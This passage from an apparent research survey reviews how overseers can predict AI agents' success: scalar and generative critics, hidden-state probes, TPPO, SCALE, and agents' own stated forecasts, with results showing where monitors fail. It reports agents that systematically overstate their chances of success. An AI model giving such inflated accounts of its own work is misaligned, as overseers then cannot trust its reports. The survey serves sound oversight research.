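Shan and colleagues tested whether attaching a value head to a bigger model improves its predictions on mathematics answers. They froze one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained scalar critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. The test set contained 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems. They had the policy finish each partial solution 16 times and used its average success as the reference value. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each critic size, then repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

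Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and at every size the error varied sharply with the random seed. A developer who trains a single value head may therefore get a noticeably worse one by bad luck, and using a larger model does not protect against this.

One proposed explanation comes from complexity theory. A scalar critic makes its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that transformers with this limit and realistic numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, a class of computations that need very few sequential steps. Others have constructed decision problems whose value function is as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P is strictly larger than TC⁰. If so, no critic of fixed depth can represent those value functions, however wide its layers are. Writing out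 intermediate reasoning adds sequential steps, which removes the limit in principle.

This argument gives a reason to try reasoning, but it doesn't establish why the heads failed. It concerns constructed worst cases, and nobody has shown that the value of a half-finished mathematics solution is one of them. Removing the limit also requires reasoning whose length can grow with the problem, and the critics in the experiment had at most 1,024 tokens. The variation between seeds suggests that the worse seeds failed at least partly because of training. Limited expressiveness would set the same minimum error for every seed, so if some seeds did much better than others, the worse ones had not reached that minimum.

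The proposed alternative is a generative critic, a language model that reasons about the partial solution and then writes a whole number from 0 to 10. The system divides this number by 10 to get the estimate $\hat v$. The critic's prompt includes the size of the policy and its recent average reward. During training, the critic receives a reward of $1 - (y - \hat v)^2$, so it has the same incentive as an ordinary value head.

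Generative critics had lower errors at every model size. Their errors fell as the models grew and varied much less with the seed. The table compares the two kinds of critic by mean squared error against the reference values. These errors are not comparable with Brier scores, which also include the unavoidable uncertainty of each individual outcome.

| Problems | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
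|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The advantage from reasoning was smallest on familiar problems and about twice as large on the others, so reasoning seems to help most where a monitor is most likely to be wrong.

Reasoning alone was not enough for accurate forecasts. GPT-5, given the same prompt but no training on the policy's outcomes, had an error of 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic had an error of 0.137 after learning to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, and 0.051 after reinforcement learning on the policy's results. When the prompt left out the details about the policy, the critic's error rose to 0.058. A strong model can judge whether a solution is sound without knowing much about the agent that produced it, but to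 forecast success it needs to know how often that agent recovers from mistakes. An overseer who asks a general-purpose model for such forecasts should at least supply the agent's record.

The better estimates improved training only modestly. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained with the generative critic scored 51.9% in a single run, compared with three-run averages of 50.9% with a pretrained scalar critic and 50.0% with GRPO. The critic generated about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of the policy's answer, so each iteration took 2.1 times the computing resources of ordinary PPO. A monitor could run the critic far less often than training does.

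### A linear probe on the model's own states

Reading the estimate from the model that is acting takes much less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) does this in a training method called POISE. The method averages the model's hidden states over the last few tokens of the prompt and, separately, over the last few tokens of its reasoning. It adds three measures of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens. For Qwen3-4B, this gives 5,123 numbers, from which a linear regression estimates the expected reward.

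The researchers compared the probe with a full-size critic for four models on five data sets covering mathematics, coding, tool calls and instruction following. Both were trained on the same 4,096 examples and predicted the model's average success over eight attempts at each new prompt. The probe's estimates correlated better with the true averages in 18 of the 20 comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's correlation was 0.87 and the critic's was 0.68 on one mathematics set; on coding, the probe's was 0.61 and the critic's was 0.06.

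This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the critic saw only the prompt while the probe also used signals from a complete attempt. The correlation of 0.06 also suggests that 4,096 examples were too few to train a model with billions of weights. Complete training runs give a fairer comparison, because PPO's critic read the partial answer at every token. The average score over 17 benchmarks was 58.1% with the probe and 57.2% with the critic for Qwen3-4B, and 49.9% and 49.3% for a second model. For training, the probe therefore works at least as well as a full-size critic.

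More elaborate probes did not correlate better than the linear one. The choice of layer also made little difference, with a correlation of 0.834 at layer 19 and 0.807 at layer 1. Since the model has done very little processing by layer 1, fairly simple features of the text and the uncertainty measures may account for much of the correlation.

POISE takes each run's baseline from a different run of the same prompt. The reason lies in the policy gradient, the average direction in which training moves the weights $\theta$. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves this average unchanged if $b$ is the same for every answer $y$ the model might give to the prompt $x$, because then

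$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

If $b$ depends on $y$, it can't move outside the sum, and the terms no longer cancel. If a probe read the finished run and predicted its reward perfectly, the baseline would equal the reward, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing. A less accurate probe could make training favour confused attempts that happen to succeed over sound solutions. A sound, confident solution might get a baseline of 0.9 and an advantage of only 0.1, while a confused attempt that succeeded by luck might get a baseline of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.9.

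So POISE samples two independent runs and uses the probe's reading of each as the baseline for the other. The trained model averaged 50.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when each run supplied its own baseline. A PPO value head avoids the problem by reading only the history before the action it helps to evaluate.

A monitor doesn't update the model, so it can safely use a reading from the run it is watching. However, the probe is trained to predict the reward of one run from the other run on the same prompt, so it estimates how often this model succeeds at that prompt. Both runs have the same true value even if one goes well and the other badly, and nothing in the training encourages the probe to tell them apart. Choi and colleagues likewise say that the estimator learns the value of the prompt and does not verify the model's own reasoning.

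An overseer could instead fit the same kind of probe to each run's own outcome. Early results for agents are discouraging, since the probes in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* had within-task AUROCs of about 0.51 in the first turns.

### Whether the value changes at the right step

Liu and colleagues tested how well an agent's critic distinguishes good actions from bad ones. They trained agents with ordinary PPO in ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping simulations. From a given point in a run, they sampled several candidate actions and played out each one several times to estimate its true value. Then they checked whether the critic ranked the better action in each pair higher. They sorted the starting points into thirds by how many steps remained.

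The critic's ranking became less accurate with distance from the end, and in the furthest third it was close to chance. Its overall reward predictions also got worse with distance. The researchers stress that a critic with some ability to predict reward can still fail to pick the better action. The ranking improved during training, though unsteadily.

Part of this decline may come from the test itself. Early in a run, the agent has time to recover from a poor choice, so two actions may differ little in value. A reference ranking based on a handful of simulated continuations will often put such actions in the wrong order, so even a perfect critic would often disagree with it.

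Wang and colleagues reduced this problem with far more simulation. They generated 128 continuations from each of nine points in each mathematics answer, between 10% and 90% of its length. They then checked whether the critic's value changed in the same direction as the success rate of the continuations from one point to the next. An ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint of training and 45.9% at the last.

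In one answer, the model correctly reduced an equation to $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then wrote that the only solution is $x = 0$. The continuations showed that this false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.99. The critic's value instead rose by 0.04.

Their remedy, TPPO, builds the value up from changes. By Bayes' rule, an action changes the odds of success in proportion to how much more often it appears in successful continuations than in failed ones:

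$$\frac{V(h_{t+1})}{1 - V(h_{t+1})} = \frac{V(h_t)}{1 - V(h_t)} \times \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid h_t, y = 1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid h_t, y = 0)}.$$

If success and failure are equally likely and the agent takes an action twice as common in successes as in failures, the odds of success double from 1:1 to 2:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 67%. Taking logarithms turns such multiplications into additions, so the TPPO critic outputs a number at every token, keeps a running sum, and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic.

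The table lists its results beside those of a ranking test by Shan and colleagues, in which critics had to pick the most promising of several candidate next segments of a solution. All the figures come from single mathematics answers. In the two tests of direction, both critics judged the same frozen policy.

| Test | Chance | Ordinary scalar critic | Alternative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two segments | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% (generative) |
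| Pick the best of eight segments | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% (generative) |
| Direction of a change in value | 50% | 50.5% | 52.7% (TPPO) |
| The same, without the noisiest reference estimates | 50% | 51.2% | 53.9% (TPPO) |

TPPO's improvement is statistically clear, and it helped training considerably. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% accuracy on mathematics with TPPO and 37.5% with ordinary PPO. Small gains in the training signal's accuracy can add up over millions of updates. A monitor checking a single run can't average over many updates, and a signal that is wrong 46% of the time is of little use for finding the bad step.

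The ByteDance study describes what the errors look like. Wu and colleagues tried to use the critic's value at each token to measure confidence in that part of a solution. The value fell when the model identified a contradiction, started guessing, or used up its token budget without much progress, but it did not fall at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction. Similarly, it rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that led there. These experiments were preliminary, and the paper shows only two examples.

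The researchers' explanation, that the critic predicts the final result and not whether each step is correct, is true but incomplete. An error the model will probably catch should hardly lower the value. But the false claim about $x = 0$ nearly always led to failure, so an accurate estimate of the final result would have dropped there. The critic appears to respond to visible signs of trouble in the text, and many mistakes look normal when the model makes them.

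### SCALE's second head for task success

SCALE is the method in which Liu and colleagues train a value head and a success head side by side. The two heads share the loss

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Bigl[\bigl(V(h_t) - G_t\bigr)^2 + \eta\,\ell(p_t, y)\Bigr],$$

where $p_t$ is the success head's estimate, $\ell$ is the logarithmic score from the previous section, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two parts.

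The difference between the heads matters most on tasks with partial rewards. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, the reward is the share of checks the agent passes, but success requires passing all of them. A value of 0.9 could mean that the agent will almost certainly pass nine of ten checks and fail the task, so an overseer who wants to know the chance of success needs the second head, which predicts it directly.

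SCALE calculates an advantage from the success estimates in the same way as from values. The change $p_{t+1} - p_t$ is the credit for one step, later changes count with shrinking weights, and the observed outcome replaces the last estimate. The method then adds this success advantage $\hat A^S_t$ to the ordinary one $\hat A^V_t$, scaled by a constant $\beta$ and a reliability weight $c$:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A^V_t + \beta c\,\hat A^S_t, \qquad c = \left[1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}\right]_0^1 \times \left[1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y - p)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}\right]_0^1.$$

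Here $\bar y$ is the success rate in the current batch of runs, and the brackets limit each factor to between 0 and 1. The first factor measures how much better the head's Brier score is than that of a constant forecast of $\bar y$. The second measures how much of the variation in outcomes the estimates explain. If the estimates are right on average, the two factors are equal, so $c$ is the square of the improvement in Brier score. In that case, with a success rate of 50% and a Brier score of 0.20, each factor is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.04, so SCALE makes little use of a mediocre success head.

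As a running check on the channel, $c$ has the same weakness as every pooled score. For the forecaster in the previous section that based its forecasts only on which task was easy and had a Brier score of 0.09, both factors are 0.64 and $c$ is 0.41, ten times that of the mediocre head. A monitor would need a version of $c$ that compares each forecast with the success rate of its own task.

Removing the success head lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter agent from 49.1% to 39.9% on AppWorld, and from 51.8% to 43.3% on BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark. Removing only the reliability weight lowered scores by about three to four points. On BFCL-v4, the reward is either 1 or 0, so the two heads have nearly the same target. The gain there probably comes from the different loss or the additional credit.

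These results show that the success head is useful for training. Liu and colleagues also write that action ranking improved, but they give ranking figures only for the ordinary critic, so the size of any improvement is unclear. Ranking actions is difficult because, according to their theoretical analysis, the method is guaranteed to preserve the average ranking of two actions only if their true chances of success differ by more than twice the head's largest error.

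The definition of success also needs checking. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the training label marks a run as successful if it ended with a score above zero, even if it ended because time ran out. A success head trained on this label can forecast a 0.95 chance of success for an agent that will never finish the task, and the forecast can be correct under that label. Labels from a flawed grader cause a more serious version of the same problem.

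### What a monitor can do with the readings

Of these experiments, only those by Liu and colleagues involve agents that act over many steps. The ByteDance study, the generative critic, POISE and TPPO all concern single answers, mostly to mathematics problems. An agent's chance of success also depends on what its environment returns, such as an error message or a missing file, which no critic can predict from the agent's text. The single-answer results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well the same methods would predict an agent's success.

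The level of the value is still useful. An overseer can rank finished runs by their last value and review the lowest first, or trust results less on tasks where the estimate was low from the start. Both uses work even if the head mainly recognises difficult tasks. Such a head is not enough for choosing between several attempts at one task, so the overseer should measure within-task AUROC before using the value that way.

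One check can reveal bias in a head before many runs have finished. If the estimates are accurate, the average change from one step to the next is zero, because any predictable rise or fall should already be in the current estimate. Suppose the success head averages 0.60 at step 10 across a thousand runs. At step 20, the average over the same runs should still be about 0.60, counting finished runs at their actual outcomes. A steady decline would mean the head is too optimistic early on. Passing this check does not prove the head is accurate, since a constant forecast at the right success rate also passes.

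A sudden drop in the predicted chance of success is a good reason to look at a run, but the reviewer should read backwards from the drop, because the mistake may have come many steps earlier. The absence of a drop is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

An overseer can locate the mistake more reliably by restarting the agent from several points in the run, which is how the researchers obtained their reference values. Distinguishing a 60% chance of success from a 40% chance with reasonable confidence takes about 48 continuations from each point, and smaller differences take many more. The overseer must also be able to restore the environment to an earlier state, which is easy for a code repository in a container but usually impossible once the agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

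## Forecasts of success in the agent's own words

An overseer can ask any agent to forecast its own success, even a commercial model with secret weights. In most tests, agents not trained to forecast were far too confident. Training an agent on the outcomes of real runs lowers its forecasts to a realistic level and makes them better at separating tasks it can do from tasks it can't. There is much less evidence that this training helps an agent recognise when a particular attempt is going wrong.

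### Asking before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial repairs to real software. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were frontier models at the start of 2026.

The forecaster was a fresh copy of the model that did the task. It could read the repository but not run code. Before the run, it saw only the task and the original repository. During the run, it read the agent's steps up to the 25%, 50% or 75% mark. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first. The last two rows of the table compare the forecasts made with the bug-finding instructions to a constant forecast equal to each model's actual success rate.

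| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
| After the run, neutral review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, neutral review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
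| AUROC, bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, bug hunt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score, constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but when it reviewed the patches, it estimated a 77% chance of success on average. Its forecasts before the run averaged 99%, so they could barely differ between tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 0.3.

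The bug hunt had the best calibration of the three main prompts, but a constant forecast would still have had a better Brier score for every model. An overseer with past outcomes can correct the overall level of the forecasts. Rescaling GPT's neutral reviews to match observed success rates reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling can't improve how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, which AUROC measures. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.64, with uncertainty of roughly 0.12 either way. Each model attempted each task once, so the models could have achieved these modest scores entirely by recognising hard tasks.

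Forecasts made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than neutral reviews for all three models, although the reviewer had more information. None of the three differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one example, the forecast before the run was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Reviewers that could run the code might have done better.

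Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered every model's average forecast and about doubled the cost. GPT's forecasts fell equally for good and bad patches, so rescaling the original forecasts could have achieved the same effect. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for bad patches than for good ones (by 0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude). A larger drop for bad patches is desirable, but the samples were again too small to establish this difference.

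Agreement among the three models was a poor guide to whether their predictions were correct. Before the run, all three predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct.

Forecasts made during the run became less confident as the work progressed, but the decline did not indicate that a run was failing. Average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other, and Claude's fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Claude's average forecast fell from 64% before the run to 17% near the end, then rose to 61% for the finished patch. These averages all cover the same 100 tasks, of which Claude solved 27, so a well-calibrated forecaster's average would have stayed near 27% throughout.

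### Confidence that grows during the run

The opposite trend appeared when agents forecast their own unfinished work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran agents on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue within its limit of 70 calls. The prompt told agents that the researchers were judging the accuracy of their estimates, not their success at the task.

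The experiment covered ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The oldest, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. The newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, so they were about a year old by December 2026.

All ten models were overconfident on average, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Barkan and colleagues carried the last forecast of each finished run forward to the later steps, so runs that ended early can't explain this trend. The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised AUROC at first, but it also climbed slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

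Most OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks by likely success as they worked. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, forecasts made after submission had a significantly higher AUROC than those made after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

It is hard to say why confidence rose in this experiment and fell in that of Kaddour and colleagues, because the models, tasks and prompts all differ. One possible reason is that Barkan's agents were judging their own work partway through, while Kaddour's forecasters were given an unfinished run that was not their own and a prompt that asked about signs of confusion. An overseer should therefore be wary of drawing strong conclusions from a rise or fall before measuring how forecasts usually move under the same prompt.

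Barkan and colleagues also tested whether these numbers relate to how a model acts. They offered models a series of nine contracts for short Python tasks, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it had accepted. Across the 512 series, half of the contracts used tasks that every tested model could solve, and the rest used tasks that none could.

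A simple rule predicted nearly all of each model's decisions: accept a contract if the stated chance of success is above some threshold, which could depend on the profit so far. The stated forecasts therefore reflect something that also guides the model's choices. Even after seeing failures, every model forecast an average success rate above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and became profitable, though its ability to tell winnable contracts from losing ones did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before, and its profit stayed around zero.

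### Forecasts by newer agents

Later models also overestimate their success. *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, scores finished work on hidden test cases. After each run, the model read its own log and forecast its score on the hidden cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. Scores dropped when the hidden cases were designed to differ from those available during development. The agents forecast only 27% of that drop, even though the prompt had pointed out the difference.

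In *AgentTime* (October 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt existing programs and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. Both overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little correlation with the real scores. On one program, both detected that the work had gone badly and estimated scores of around 70%, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores in the same study, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Strong agents are therefore not always overconfident. In the reported results, Opus 5 was asked for its estimate in a separate message, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were asked in the same message as the task, which may explain part of the reversal.

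Small models tend to be worse at forecasting their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they took any action. The forecasts of GLM-5.2, a large open model, were 13 to 15 points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 to 41 points too high. Every model gave lower forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but its forecasts fell less than its success rate did.

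Inflated forecasts can still help in choosing what to examine first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as literal chances of success.

How well a forecast ranks runs also depends on when the agent makes it and on the kind of task. *Last Step Matters* covers five open models, the largest of them Kimi K2.6, on web research tasks. Halfway through a run, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but 31% of runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. It rose in successful runs and fell in failed ones, so the final forecasts ranked runs much better than the earlier ones.

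Agents change direction very often during web search, which weakens their early forecasts. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run.

Coding agents change direction less often, perhaps because their edits stay in place and constrain what they can do next. On a command-line benchmark, forecasts from three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the run, while the average on search tasks was at most 0.60. These figures pool different tasks, so they may partly reflect how easily agents recognise a hard task in each setting. In a test on web search, asking for the forecast in three different ways did not change the general pattern.

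### Why search raises confidence and code execution lowers it

The tools an agent uses can raise or lower its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, without tools, with a tool but no additional training, and with the tool after reinforcement learning in its use. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings.

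| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, factual | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, factual | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

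The questions are the same across each row, so the changes can't come from the tool turning hard questions into easy ones. Xuan and colleagues attribute them to the kind of feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, a clear sign that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer. Searching may also raise confidence by itself, as if the agent had done enough research.

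This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. It paired search only with factual questions and code only with mathematics, so the results don't show how search would affect confidence in mathematics. The code interpreter also reduced the model's accuracy until the model was trained with it. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 63.4% without the tool to 48.6% with it, then rose to 77.0% after training. Some of the initial loss of confidence may therefore have come from using an unfamiliar tool poorly.

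Even after training with the interpreter, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was at least 0.868 on every set of math problems. Barkan's agents could also run code, and several still became more overconfident as they worked. Feedback from code can help only if the errors that matter produce error messages.

Xuan and colleagues then trained agents to state their confidence more accurately, using a reward that is always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one and also depends on the stated confidence. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent's calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.303, its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, and its accuracy rose slightly. Similar training with the Python interpreter reduced calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024. In all of these cases, the agent was judging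 an answer it had already found, but an overseer who wants a warning during the run needs a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet.

### Training an agent to forecast the outcome of its run

Hathidara trained agents for this purpose in work from October 2026. The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model from 2024. It worked in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, which generates text-adventure games.

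At each step, the prompt contains the task, a log of the run so far, the current observation and a list of allowed actions. The agent copies one action from the list. On the next line, inside a confidence tag, it writes its percentage confidence that the run will eventually succeed, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It writes nothing else, so its reasoning isn't visible. A missing or malformed tag counts as 50.

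Every forecast in a run is labeled with the run's outcome, as in training a value head. No one then has to judge whether each action was correct, which is often unclear in tasks with many possible solutions.

In the basic version, a forecast $c$ (rescaled to between 0 and 1) in a run with outcome $y$ earns the reward

$$r = 1 - (c-y)^2 + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c) + 0.2\,e.$$

The first part is 1 minus the Brier score. The middle part is a spread bonus, highest at $c = 0.5$, which discourages the agent from writing only 0 or 100. The last part is a small bonus for a well-formed tag, where $e$ is 1 if the tag is valid and 0 otherwise.

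The spread bonus has a side effect. If the true chance of success is $p$, setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the best forecast as

$$c^* = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4},$$

which differs from $p$ unless $p$ is 0.5. A true chance of 5.7%, for example, gives a best forecast of 18%.

The agent learns by group-relative training, the method behind GRPO. In each of 120 rounds, it attempts four tasks six times each. Step $t$ of run $i$ receives the advantage

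$$A_{i,t} = (y_i - \bar y) + (r_{i,t} - \bar r),$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar r$ are averages over the six runs of the same task. The first bracket rewards success and the second rewards an accurate forecast. The method needs no additional labels, because GRPO already runs each task several times and records the outcomes.

Suppose two of the six runs succeed. The first bracket then gives every step of a failed run −0.33. Without the two bonuses, a forecast of 80% in a failed run scores 0.36, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.99. If the group's average score is 0.75, the total advantages are −0.72 and −0.09. Training discourages both steps because the run failed, but it discourages the overconfident one about eight times as strongly.

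If all six runs fail, the first bracket is zero and only the forecasts matter. Training then pushes every forecast on that task towards zero, including the one at the first step.

### What the forecasts gained in ALFWorld

Hathidara trained five agents in the live ALFWorld environment and tested them on 128 new tasks. The control received only the bonus for a valid tag, while the other four received versions of the forecast reward. "Balanced" versions give successes and failures equal total weight within each group. "Dispersion" versions replace the spread bonus with one for forecasts that differ from the group's average.

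In the table, "early" means the first three steps. Calibration error covers all steps, and the constant forecast is the agent's own success rate.

| Training | Task success | Early AUROC | Calibration error | Early Brier score | Constant forecast | Early within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 0.229 | 0.161 | 0.606 |
| Valid tag only | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.229 | 0.153 | 0.571 |
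| Brier, spread | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.585 |
| Balanced Brier, spread | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.657 |
| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.661 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.587 |

Early AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, with little change in task success. The control shows that practice in writing valid tags was not enough to produce these improvements.

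Most of the fall in calibration error comes from learning the base rate. In the untrained agent's data, 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast of 5.7% has a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054 over all steps. The agent with the basic reward gave an average forecast of 16%, close to the 18% that its spread bonus favours, so much of its remaining calibration error probably comes from the reward itself.

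The early steps are a better test because long failed runs do not dominate them. On these steps, the trained agents beat the constant forecast by 3% to 12%. This gain in information is modest compared with the fall in calibration error.

The gain comes from better distinguishing tasks the agent will complete from tasks it will fail. When Hathidara averaged each task's early forecasts and used only these averages to rank steps, AUROC was 0.825 before training and 0.848 to 0.897 after it. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well after seeing the result of an action or two, but its forecasts at the first step carried almost no information. With random sampling turned off, it wrote exactly 50 for all 64 tasks. Training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, so the agent had learned to predict failure before receiving any feedback from the environment.

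Hathidara attributes this to the groups in which every run has the same outcome. Training on these groups teaches the agent to give a low forecast from the first step on tasks it always fails, but the groups contain no contrast between good and bad attempts.

Within-task AUROC did not improve. Hathidara had chosen it in advance as the main test, and no agent passed. The values in the last column of the table rise for two agents, but each agent had a different set of tasks with both successes and failures. On tasks that had both outcomes before and after training, the estimated changes were all negative (−0.026 to −0.092), and none was statistically significant.

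These comparisons rest on only 7 to 13 tasks per agent. Taken at face value, their confidence intervals rule out improvements of more than about 0.06. However, the agent trained with the Brier reward and dispersion bonus had a within-task AUROC 0.127 higher than the control's. That difference is statistically significant but rests on five tasks. Hathidara also trained each agent only once, so the differences between the reward versions could be due to chance.

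The trained forecasts are most useful to an overseer for picking out the steps that deserve the most trust. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training. Training did not help with choosing which tasks to let the agent attempt. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, its success rate would be 36% before training and 35% to 36% after.

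A larger agent with 14 billion parameters showed a smaller gain in AUROC, from 0.697 to 0.729, and the interval for the change includes zero. Too few of its tasks had both successful and failed attempts for a useful within-task comparison.

### The exception in TextWorld

Hathidara repeated the live training in TextWorld with the basic reward, and the forecasts did get better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. On tasks that could be compared before and after training, within-task AUROC increased by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Both increases are statistically significant, but the gain disappeared over the whole run.

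Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, and the agent writes its first forecast after choosing an action. Any difference between attempts at this step must therefore come from that action or from chance. The agent may have learned that some first actions are better than others. Task success also rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Over the first three steps, average within-task AUROC went from 0.476 to 0.506, so the trained agent still predicted success about as well as chance. The control that only learned to write valid tags reached 0.517. Hathidara could not determine whether the improvement came from the forecast reward or from the agent writing more valid tags in the early steps.

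Live training in WebShop was inconclusive. The agent succeeded in 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% after it, and only two or three tasks had both successes and failures.

### Step count and token entropy as rivals

Over complete ALFWorld runs, ranking steps by how early they came still predicted success better than the agents' stated forecasts after training. The ranking gave pooled AUROCs of 0.827 to 0.845, compared with 0.742 to 0.799 for the four trained agents' forecasts. Within the first three steps, the ranking is no better than chance, so the early gains must come from something other than step position.

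Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs, which takes far fewer resources than live training. The pooled AUROC of the stated forecasts rose in all three environments, from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld, and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. The form of the forecast reward made little difference. In WebShop, six versions, including one that rewarded only the order of the forecasts, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, compared with 0.559 for training without a forecast reward.

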